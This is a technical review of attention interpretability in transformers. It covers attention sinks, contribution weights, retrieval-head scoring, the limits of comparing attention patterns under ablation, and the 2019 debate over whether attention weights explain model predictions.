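| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the visual sinks have almost no effect on the output. In Gemma-4, they receive a similar share of attention but dominate the output. A ratio above 1 means that other tokens partly cancel what the sinks add.

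The difference comes from how far back the models can attend. Most Gemma-4 layers have a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited stretch of text and image before it. The image is so long that the question can't reach the text before the image, including the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60 per cent to 14–19 per cent, and the text before the image gained 37–49 per cent. Image tokens seem to have been receiving attention that would otherwise have gone to the text out of reach, although shrinking the image also blurs it, which could have contributed to the change.

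Zhang and colleagues then removed the visual sinks by editing their keys but not their values. A visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so the edit sets its component in that direction to a level typical of image tokens. In the first four models in the table, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The most-attended image token never lay on the object in question before the edit, but it did for 16 to 72 per cent of images afterwards, depending on the model. The original attention pattern was therefore a misleading guide to which parts of the image affected the answers, since the sinks had almost no effect on them.

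The same edit changed the predicted probabilities more in Gemma-4, with a KL divergence of up to 0.53, compared with at most 0.004 in the other four models. But the edit hardly reduced the attention to Gemma-4's sinks, so this isn't a clean test of what they do. The table gives better evidence that they matter, because removing their vectors greatly changes the direction of the layer's output.

Both kinds of sink can occur in one model. In DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, Fesser and colleagues found sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, mostly in the early and middle layers. In the deeper layers they found sinks with values of normal length, which add nearly the same vector to every position. Setting the short values to zero hardly changed the final layer's output, but replacing them with ordinary values disrupted it. Zeroing the normal-length values did substantial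 damage. Replacing them with sink values from a different image did much less, so most of what these sinks add doesn't depend on the image.

Su and colleagues define a sink partly by its low information content. That definition suits the near-zero sinks, but in cases like Gemma-4 it assumes what should be tested. Fesser and colleagues define sinks by attention alone and then test what they do, which seems safer.

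### Passive store or active suppression?

Su and colleagues describe a sink as a "numerical reservoir" for attention that has no useful target. On this view, the sink is passive, and its value is small so that it does no harm. Cunningham and Muça Cirone, however, argue that sinks in language models actively suppress information.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the values of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way, with an average alignment of about 0.2. The first token's value points slightly against them, at about −0.2. If no token is relevant to a head and it spreads a little attention over hundreds of them, their values partly add up and shift the output in their shared direction. The first token's value counteracts that shift.

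In a simplified case with numbers instead of vectors, the ordinary values average +1 and the sink's value is −0.25. The output is −0.25 with all attention on the sink, but 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 with 80 per cent there. The head's output is therefore smallest when the sink gets most of the attention but not all. Real values are only partly opposed, so the output shrinks without vanishing, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that it was shortest when the sink's share was well below 1. If the sink were merely a place to put attention, one would expect the output to keep shrinking as that share grew.

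They also scaled the first token's value down towards zero in layers 2 to 30 and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose steadily, which counts against the idea that the sink is just a harmless place to put attention, since shrinking a harmless value further should have little effect.

The zero-ablation result is weaker evidence that the sink's function is suppression. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, that token's value in a given head is the same in every text. It can't carry information about the text, and the head can vary only how much of this fixed vector it adds. Later layers may have come to rely on the vector for reasons unrelated to cancelling noise, which is the usual problem with zero ablation.

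Other measurements are hard to reconcile with a purely passive account of sinks in language models. Mudarisov and colleagues found the first token's value pointing against the others in all five of their models, with median alignments between −0.1 and −0.2. They interpret the sink as performing a learned subtraction. In Zhang and colleagues' first four models, the text sink's vector is 38 to 66 per cent as long as the head's whole output. In the DINOv2 zeroing experiment, however, sinks behaved almost exactly as the passive account predicts, so the two accounts may be true of different heads. There is good evidence that sinks often subtract something, but the claim that they do so to suppress noise is still a plausible hypothesis.

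### Removing tokens by score

If contribution weights measure importance better than attention weights do, removing the tokens that contribution weights rank highest should do more damage, and removing those they rank lowest should do less. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, using math problems and educational web pages. In each layer, they averaged each token's score over all later positions, then zeroed the projected values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens.

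The experiments compared four scores. The first was the raw attention weight, the second multiplied it by the length of the value vector, the third also divided by the length of the layer's output, and the fourth was the absolute value of the contribution weight. The contribution weight did best in both directions, and raw attention generally did worst. Most of the improvement came from including alignment. On several question-answering tasks, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its normal accuracy with more tokens removed when those tokens were selected by contribution weight.

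The main test protected sinks from removal. When the researchers dropped this protection and removed the tokens with the most attention, the models collapsed immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see this as a failure of raw attention, because it ranks sinks as if they were meaningful content. But the test counts more damage from removing the top tokens as success, so raw attention would have scored best here. Which method is better depends on whether an "important" token is one that carries information about the text or one that the model needs to function. The first meaning is usually the relevant one for explaining an answer, and contribution weights are better at identifying tokens that are important in that sense.

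A contribution weight also doesn't show whether a head's output raises or lowers the answer's score. The token "Mary" would have a large contribution weight in GPT-2 small's negative name movers, because its value makes up most of their output, yet these heads lower its score. To find out a head's effect, one has to compare its output with the answer.

### Retrieval heads that don't copy

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) makes that comparison with a method called LOCOS, using it to find retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text. The standard way to find these heads is to hide a short fact (the needle) in a long document and ask about it. Wu and colleagues' 2025 detector credits a head whenever its most-attended token is in the needle and matches the token the model then outputs.

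Wu and colleagues' method works only if the answer is a word the head copies from the place it attends to. Suppose the needle connects a person called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks for the person. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write something that raises the model's score for "Yuki", but the method doesn't count this because the attended words don't match the answer. On NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions avoid the needle's own wording, the top head's average score under the method fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03.

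LOCOS replaces the matching rule with a measure of what the head writes. Let $u_y$ be the vector that the model multiplies with the residual stream to get the logit of the correct token $y$. The amount that one head adds to this logit by reading token $j$ is approximately

$$\phi_{ij} = u_y \cdot (a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j) .$$

The score adds up how much a head raises the correct answer's logit from the needle's tokens, then subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In an invented example, the needle is 12 tokens in a text of 3,000, and a head adds 4.7 to the logit from the needle and 58.3 from the other 2,988 tokens combined. The average contribution from 12 of those other tokens is 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. A head that raises the logit equally from every token scores close to zero.

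Gema and colleagues applied LOCOS to three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma-3 and one of OLMo-3.1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They scored the heads on NoLiMa questions that each model answered correctly, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Then they ablated the top-scoring heads and tested each model on 800 other questions, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

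| How the heads were chosen (Qwen3-8B) | Score after ablating 5 heads | Score after ablating 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, the score fell to nearly zero in four of the other five models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Performance stayed near normal on simple sums and on recalling facts without a text, so the heads are fairly specific to retrieval. But they aren't specific to indirect questions, because scores on ordinary needle tests also fell in five of the six models.

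Unlike the older rule, LOCOS takes into account what heads write and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues kept the comparison but used only attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 heads chosen this way left a score of 0.148, compared with 0.292 for the older rule and 0.000 for LOCOS. So about half of the improvement came from the comparison, and the other half from including what the heads write.

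In the other models, the benefit of measuring what heads write varied. LOCOS was clearly better in Qwen3-32B, where ablating 50 heads lowered the score to 0.077, against 0.346 for the attention-only version. It was also better in Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version was better, with a score of 0.118 after ablating 20 heads, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues could not fully explain this reversal. They conclude that measuring what heads write makes the choice of heads more reliable across models, which is fair and more modest than a conclusion based on Qwen3-8B alone would be.

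The test may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the right answer's logit, and ablating them is bound to lower it. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they say raise the right answer's logit using text outside the needle, and performance stayed near normal. This control is imperfect, because a head that reads the needle and lowers the right answer's logit also gets a negative score. Two tests that were not used to choose the heads provide better support. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 LOCOS heads cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories that require keeping track of an object. Across both tests and all six models, LOCOS heads were the most damaging choice of heads to ablate in six of twelve cases.

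The ablation changes where a head attends by replacing its query with the average query. The head can no longer direct its attention according to the text, but its output-value part stays intact. The experiment confirms that the model needs these heads to find the needle, but it doesn't show how much depends on the particular vectors they write.

LOCOS also measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it can miss an early head whose output becomes useful only after a later MLP block processes it. When Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time, only two of the ten most important heads in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim only that the LOCOS heads matter as a group.

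## Why can attention patterns stay the same when the circuit is removed?

Removing a circuit can change how a model works even when its attention patterns stay nearly the same, so comparing the patterns before and after can miss what the circuit does. The model computes many of its patterns before the circuit writes anything, so removing the circuit can't change those. The circuit can also affect the answer without changing any later pattern.

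### The order of computation

A head computes its attention weights before it uses them to mix the values, and only then adds its output $o$ to the residual stream:

$$x_\ell \;\to\; (q, k, v) \;\to\; a \;\to\; o \;\to\; x_{\ell+1} .$$

Researchers usually ablate a head by replacing its output $o$. The head has already computed its attention weights $a$ by then, so its pattern stays exactly the same whatever the replacement. The other heads in the layer read the same input $x_\ell$, so their patterns stay the same too, as do all patterns in earlier layers. This holds for any transformer of this type, provided both runs use the same text.

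Take the three name movers in GPT-2 small, which sit in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0). Removing them can't change any pattern in layers 0 to 9, which is 120 of the 144. Researchers often compare patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. It can't fall below 0 here, because attention weights are never negative. Even if the other 24 patterns had nothing in common with the originals, the mean similarity would be at least

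$$\frac{120 \times 1 + 24 \times 0}{144} = 0.83 .$$

This minimum depends on the first layer in which the researcher removes something, not on how much the removed heads matter to the task.

| First layer with an ablated head | Patterns that cannot change | Lowest possible mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 96 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 144 | 1.00 |

The minimum is even higher if the ablation affects only some positions. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at one position can't affect the positions before it. The name movers act at the last word, "to". If a researcher ablates them only there, only the last row of each attention pattern in later layers can change. The sixteen-token sentence has 2,304 rows across the 144 heads, and only 24 of them can change, so the mean similarity per row is at least about 0.99.

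*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which most of an effect disappeared under these conditions. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, some Bs and some Cs, followed by 50 As. The experiment measured how the proportion of Bs affected the preference of a small model, Pythia-410M, between the answers "various" and "successful". When the Bs came first, zeroing one of the model's 384 heads at the last position removed 91 per cent of the effect, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. Each prompt has at least 250 tokens and only the last row of any attention pattern could change, so the mean similarity per row between the patterns before and after zeroing must have been at least 0.996.

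*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that an edit at layer 1 of a Qwen2.5 model left that layer's attention to the first token exactly unchanged. In layer 2, attention to the first token differed by 0.021 on average between edits in opposite directions.

### Edges into values

Heads in later layers do read the altered residual stream, but it can enter them in three places. If a researcher cuts an edge into a later head's values, the projected values change from $\tilde v_j$ to $\tilde v'_j$ and the head's output changes by

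$$\Delta o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(\tilde v'_j - \tilde v_j) .$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are the same in both runs because they depend only on queries and keys. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token where an earlier head has stored the answer, and this information adds 3 to the correct answer's logit per unit of attention. Cutting the value edge lowers that logit by $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ without changing where the head attends.

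Cutting an edge into a head's values doesn't change that head's pattern, but it can change the patterns of later heads. In the John and Mary circuit, the steering heads receive the position of the first John through their values. Cutting the edges that carry this position leaves the steering heads' patterns unchanged but changes their output. That output feeds into the name movers' queries, so the name movers' patterns shift.

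When the whole route to the output consists of value edges, no pattern along it changes. Elhage and colleagues describe two heads linked in this way as a "virtual attention head", whose pattern is the product of the two real ones:

$$A^{h_2 \circ h_1} = A^{h_2} A^{h_1} .$$

For example, two heads might both attend to the previous token. The first copies information from token 1 to token 2, and the second copies it to token 3. Token 3 then has information from token 1, although neither head attends directly from token 3 to token 1. Cutting the edge between the heads stops this transfer but leaves both attention patterns unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that such chains had little effect on prediction error in the two-layer model they examined, but they suspect that chains matter more in larger models.

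*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) gives an extreme example of this separation. After an initial period of ordinary training, its method replaces some heads' patterns with fixed tables that are the same for every input. These heads' outputs still vary with the text because their values do. Ablating other parts of the model could not change these patterns, even if it greatly changed the output.

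An attention pattern may also reveal little about the content a model moves. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small model trained to look up one bit at a given memory address. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent for any other bit. Yet for most addresses, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the right cell. Patching the residual stream one position and layer at a time revealed the information's route, which the attention patterns had not shown.

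### Paths that avoid attention

MLP blocks have no attention patterns. The last MLP block in GPT-2 small comes after all the attention layers, so removing it can change the answer while leaving all 144 patterns unchanged.

Heads can also write directly to the logits. McDougall and colleagues found that most of the effect of head 10.7 on prediction error takes this direct path. Cutting that path alone would remove most of that effect without changing any attention pattern, including those in layer 11.

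Some models, such as Pythia-160M, run the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer in parallel, so the final rescaling is the only later step that can respond when a last-layer head is removed. Rushing and Nanda used such a head to isolate the effect of the rescaling. Zeroing the head changed the logits but left every attention pattern the same. It sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution had been increasing it.

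### When queries and keys barely move

Cutting an edge into a query or key can shift a pattern, but the shift may be tiny. From the softmax formula, the ratio of a head's attention to two tokens is

$$\ln \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

If the cut changes the query by $\delta$, the difference between the attention scores of tokens $j$ and $m$ changes by $\delta \cdot (k_j - k_m)/\sqrt{d}$. A signal therefore affects the attention pattern only by changing some tokens' scores more than others, and one that raises every score by the same amount has no effect.

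Several components may also make the same distinction between tokens. Suppose four heads each add 1 to Mary's attention score relative to John's, and there are no other tokens to attend to. Mary then gets 0.982 of the attention. Removing one head lowers this to 0.953, while removing all four lowers it to 0.5. A researcher who removes the heads one at a time would see four nearly unchanged patterns.

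The softmax also flattens large differences between scores. If Mary's score exceeds John's by 10, halving the gap lowers Mary's share only from 0.99995 to 0.993. *AtP* (2024), which examines attribution patching, identifies this saturation as a reason gradients miss important queries and keys, since the gradient at a saturated weight is close to zero. It corrects for this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key.

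Some heads attend mainly by position, for instance to the previous token. In GPT-2 small, position information is already in the starting vector, and ablating heads or MLP blocks doesn't remove it from there. These heads' patterns should therefore be among the most stable, whether or not the information they move is still intact.

Some indirect evidence suggests that damage often stays local. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one layer typically affected only a few later layers. But they measured the layers' contributions to the logits, not their attention patterns, so the patterns could still have changed in layers they counted as unaffected.

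### How similarity scores hide a change

Patterns that do change may still look almost identical by the usual measure. Suppose a head divides its attention between a sink, a token that supports Mary and a token that supports John. Per unit of attention, the projected values of these tokens contribute 0, +10 and −10 respectively to the logit difference.

| | Sink | Supports Mary | Supports John | Contribution to the logit difference |
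|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.6 |
| After | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.6 |

The head has gone from helping the right answer to opposing it equally strongly. Yet the cosine similarity of the two rows is

$$\frac{0.90^2 + 2 \times 0.08 \times 0.02}{0.90^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.02^2} = \frac{0.8132}{0.8168} = 0.996 .$$

The shared weight on the sink dominates both sums. If the same swap happened in all 24 heads of GPT-2 small's last two layers, the mean similarity over the whole model would be 0.999. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), whose similarity is only 0.47.

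How much a shift in attention can matter depends on the values as well:

$$\|\Delta o_i\| \le \max_j \|\tilde v_j\| \sum_j |a'_{ij} - a_{ij}| .$$

In the example, the weights change by 0.06 each, or 0.12 in total, and the largest value is 10. The limit is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, which is exactly the change in the head's contribution. If the values were a hundred times smaller, the same shift in weights would be negligible, so no single similarity threshold can separate harmless shifts from harmful ones in every head.

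Averaging over positions has a similar effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested features in Gemma and Llama models that, according to its analysis of the weights, draw attention to a token through its key. Zeroing such a feature typically changed the mean attention to that token by only about 0.001, though this was 9 to 37 times the change for comparison features of the same strength. The mean was taken over many later positions, typically 50 to 80. A change of 0.001 averaged over 60 positions would be 0.06 if it were concentrated in a single row, the same as in the example above.

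### What researchers have measured

The architecture guarantees that some attention patterns stay the same when a circuit is removed, but how much the others change has to be measured. The measurements below cover a few heads or a particular set of effects, so they don't measure how similar a whole model's patterns remain.

McDougall and colleagues studied the two negative heads in the John and Mary task, which normally attend more to Mary than to the first John. They replaced the signal these heads receive from the name movers with its value from prompts containing three unrelated names. Both heads then attended to the two names about equally, with the gap in attention shrinking to 0.08 in head 10.7 and 0.0006 in head 11.10.

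In another experiment, they limited head 10.7's key inputs to the part that comes from each token without its context. On web text where the head was most useful, its attention to the most-attended tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Both experiments changed queries or keys directly and, as expected, caused large shifts in particular heads. These shifts would barely change a mean over all 144 heads.

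Researchers can also measure how much of an ablation's effect depends on changes in later attention patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) distinguishes full ablation from pattern-preserving ablation, in which researchers run the ablated model with its attention patterns fixed to those of the intact model. The ablation can then still change later values, but not where any head attends.

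*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) used both kinds of ablation and obtained similar results. This suggests that the ablated heads mattered mostly through what they wrote rather than through their influence on later attention patterns. The evidence is direct but limited, because the paper reports results only for the pattern-preserving version.

*SMELT* (2026) studies models that pass the text through the same block of layers twice. In texts of up to 4,096 tokens, more than half of the eight most-attended tokens were the same on both passes. The values changed more than the queries or keys. So even without ablation, a trained model can attend to mostly the same tokens and retrieve different content.

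### Testing patterns and values separately

A more informative comparison would include only the rows that could have changed, those in later layers at or after the ablated positions. It would show attention to sinks separately rather than leave it out, because a sink's large weight can hide changes elsewhere, but some sinks carry content. Even then, a similarity score can't show how much a change in attention affects the answer. To measure this, a researcher can patch the attention pattern and the values one at a time.

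Suppose a head reads two tokens. On the clean prompt, its attention weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the tokens' values contribute (2, −1) to the logit difference per unit of attention. On the corrupted prompt, the weights are (0.3, 0.7) and the values (1, −1). Combining them gives four possible outputs:

| | Clean values | Corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pattern | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted pattern | −0.1 | −0.4 |

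The difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is 1.8. Restoring only the pattern recovers 1.0 (56 per cent), and restoring only the values recovers 0.3 (17 per cent). The remaining 28 per cent appears only when both are restored, because the head then gives more attention to a token that also has a larger value.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies this kind of test to a model that processes images and text. A "key patch" recomputes one head's attention scores to the image tokens using keys from another run, and leaves its values and all other heads unchanged. A "value patch" keeps the head's own attention weights but takes the values from elsewhere. The study first applies each attention patch to all 1,152 heads, one at a time, and uses random heads from the same layers as a comparison.

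A patch can also create a change in attention that the original inputs would not produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) analyses a common method that copies only one learned direction of an internal vector from one run to another. Let $\Delta$ be the full difference between the two vectors and $g$ the gradient of a head's attention score. To a first approximation, copying the whole vector changes the score by $g \cdot \Delta$, but copying the most effective direction changes it by

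$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g \cdot \Delta + \|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) .$$

If the real difference has no effect on the score, the first quantity is zero, but the second can still be large. A researcher might then conclude that the information controls where the head attends, even though only the artificial patch does. Repeating the patch with the attention weights held fixed shows how much of the measured effect came through attention.

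Holding patterns fixed also does not explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that earlier maps of how features influence one another omitted this explanation, which was often the crux of the task. Their method explains attention scores through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the map.

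### When patterns do change

Removing components from early layers can change most of a model's attention patterns, because nearly every head is in a later layer. Backup heads also change where they attend when the name movers are removed.

Some interventions change a head's own attention pattern by design. Gema and colleagues ablated retrieval heads by replacing their queries before the heads computed their attention weights. Deleting weights from the query or key matrices also acts before that step. If a head has no bias terms and its query matrix becomes entirely zero, every token gets the same score, so the head's attention becomes uniform.

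Patterns can also diverge once a model starts generating text, even if the ablation couldn't have changed them directly. Suppose the intact model continues the sentence with "Mary" and the ablated model with "John". The seventeenth token then differs between the two runs, so even the heads in layer 0 receive different inputs at that position. The first sixteen rows of the layer 0 patterns stay the same, but the new row and every row after it can differ.

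When the intact and ablated models generate different answers, their attention patterns may differ partly because of the ablation and partly because the models are processing different words. To separate these effects, a researcher can run both models on the same text, including the intact model's answer, and compare the patterns token by token.

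## Do different attention patterns mean different computations?

Different attention patterns don't necessarily mean different computations. A researcher can sometimes replace a model's attention pattern with a completely different one and get the same answer. Two models trained on the same task can also solve it equally well with patterns that have little in common. The first demonstrations, in 2019, started a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. That dispute was mostly about recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, so only part of it applies to today's language models.

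### The 2019 dispute

Most of the models in the dispute had a single attention layer. A recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a vector $h_t$ for each word. The attention layer averaged these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and a classifier read the average:

$$\hat y = f\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) .$$

When a model has only one attention head and no later layers, its attention weights seem to show how much each word counted. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if this is right, very different weights should produce a different prediction. They kept the word vectors and the classifier fixed and first shuffled the weights at random. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01.

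For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Alternative weights concentrated on "was" also gave 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where moving attention away from a few key words did change the prediction, probably because those words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

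Different attention weights can produce nearly the same output in a recurrent network because the network mixes information between words before the attention layer. If every word's vector already encodes that a review is negative, any weights give nearly the same average. Jain and Wallace's own comparison fits this explanation. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37 with a recurrent network, but 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

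Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model changed its decision. In models that attend to the sentences of a document, the decision stayed the same in 84 to 90 per cent of documents whether they removed the top-weighted sentence or a random one. They then removed items one by one until the decision changed, ranking them from highest to lowest by either attention weight or gradient. In every model that mixed information from different words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

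Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights. They proposed four tests:

1. Train the same model with uniform attention, so that every word gets an equal weight. If it does as well, the dataset can't show whether attention explains anything. They dropped two news datasets for this reason.
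2. Train the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences they hardly varied. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so finding one more different pattern there means little.
3. Give the trained weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help it.
4. Train a whole second model to match the first model's predictions $\hat y_b$ while keeping its attention weights $\alpha_a$ far from the first model's, by minimizing

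$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) .$$

TVD is the distance between the two predictions, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards more unusual attention. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, recurrent model's weights | Simple network, adversarial model's weights |
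|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The fourth test supports Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. On full film reviews, the adversarial model scored 0.905, as good as the original, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale where 0.693 means no overlap. So this design can reach the same predictions with almost unrelated attention patterns. But in three of the four datasets the simple network did poorly with the adversarial weights, and on the film reviews it did worse than with uniform weights. This is probably because the adversarial model's recurrent network moves information to unusual positions, where its attention then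 collects it. The original weights do mark informative words, even though the model could have predicted as well with different weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention weights may give a plausible account of a prediction, but researchers who want the one faithful account should be wary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that the adversarial test can't separate a false reason from another good one unless the researcher knows which explanations are reasonable for the dataset. For example, if a review contains both "waste" and "boring", a model that attends to "boring" may have found another good reason for its prediction.

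### What carries over to transformers

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that training recurrent models with uniform attention reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 0.8 points, from 90.7 per cent. On a task where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent. They concluded that attention weights can't count as explanations in single-text classification but are more interpretable in tasks where attention matters.

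That large drop is weaker evidence than it looks. In the two-sentence model, the classifier reads only a weighted average of the first sentence. The second sentence affects the answer only by setting the weights, so making them uniform removes its influence and leaves the model guessing among three options. The weights carry information in this design, but that doesn't make every highly weighted word important. This reliance on the weights may also be why adversarial training in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) failed to produce different attention on two-sentence tasks.

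Vashishth and colleagues also imposed uniform weights on models already trained with ordinary attention. On film reviews, the score fell by 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 for a model trained with uniform attention from the start. On one translation dataset, it fell from 31.3 to 1.9, while a model trained with uniform attention scored 20.9. A model that does well when trained with uniform attention has therefore probably learned a different computation, so its success doesn't show that the original model made no use of its attention weights.

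In a transformer too, the vector at the position of "waste" can contain information from other words after the first layer, so a head that attends to that position in layer 8 may be picking up information from those words instead. This part of the 2019 criticism applies directly, but the measurements don't transfer, because a transformer has many heads in many layers, and only attention can move information between positions. Serrano and Smith warned that the kind of attention transformers use might behave differently.

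*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)* (2019) made attention uniform in one layer at a time of the transformer BERT and measured how well each layer's vectors predicted recordings of brain activity. Predictions got worse for deep layers but improved for shallow layers with contexts of up to 25 words. The intervention also replaced the layer's value matrices, so the change in attention may not have caused either result.

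### Solving brackets with uniform attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers on a task simple enough to prove things about. The model reads a string of brackets, such as "( [ ]", and predicts which bracket can come next. A closing bracket must match the latest unmatched open bracket, which here is the round one. The natural solution is a head that attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had built and observed transformers that do this.

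Uniform attention can solve the task too. Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and its depth of nesting. A head in the second layer attends equally to all of them. Its values are set so that an opening bracket writes some vector and the matching closing bracket writes exactly the opposite. For "( [ ]", leaving out the start token, the head writes

$$\tfrac13\left(v_{(} + v_{[} - v_{[}\right) = \tfrac13\, v_{(} .$$

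Every completed pair cancels, so only the unmatched brackets remain. Normalisation removes the factor of one third, and the next MLP block finds the deepest unmatched bracket and predicts its partner. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer of this kind works for strings of any length. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99 per cent accurate.

More generally, they prove that the pattern has to meet only one condition. Let $s(y, x)$ be the score that a head at bracket $y$ gives to bracket $x$ before the softmax. For every matching pair of an opening bracket $o$ and a closing bracket $c$,

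$$s(y, o) - s(y, c)$$

must be the same for every closing bracket $y$ that leaves something open. A constant gap between scores means a constant ratio between attention weights, so one fixed choice of values can make the pair cancel every time. Uniform attention meets the condition because the gap is always zero, but so do countless other patterns.

The proof that this balance is necessary repeatedly inserts the same completed pair of brackets into a string. If each copy made a net contribution to the head's output, enough copies would outweigh the unmatched bracket, and the model would lose the information it needs to choose the right closing bracket.

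The theorem has strong assumptions:

- The model has two layers, and the first passes on only each bracket's type and depth.
- Nesting has a maximum depth, and every bracket's value is nonzero after normalisation.
- The model predicts perfectly at every length, as measured by squared error.
- For the proof that balance is sufficient, the brackets' vectors are linearly independent and a six-layer MLP follows the head.

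A second theorem allows errors, but only extremely small ones. For strings of 33 brackets, where the two bracket types are equally likely and so are opening and closing brackets, the theorem requires a loss below $2 \times 10^{-40}$. These requirements limit the claim that every good solution is balanced. They matter much less for the claim that very different patterns can solve the task, which only requires such solutions to exist.

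Wen and colleagues trained small transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not attend to the latest unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on one test string was 2.20, close to the 2.85 for random patterns. It was only 0.24 in one version where the first layer passed on just type and depth, so how much the patterns vary depends on the architecture.

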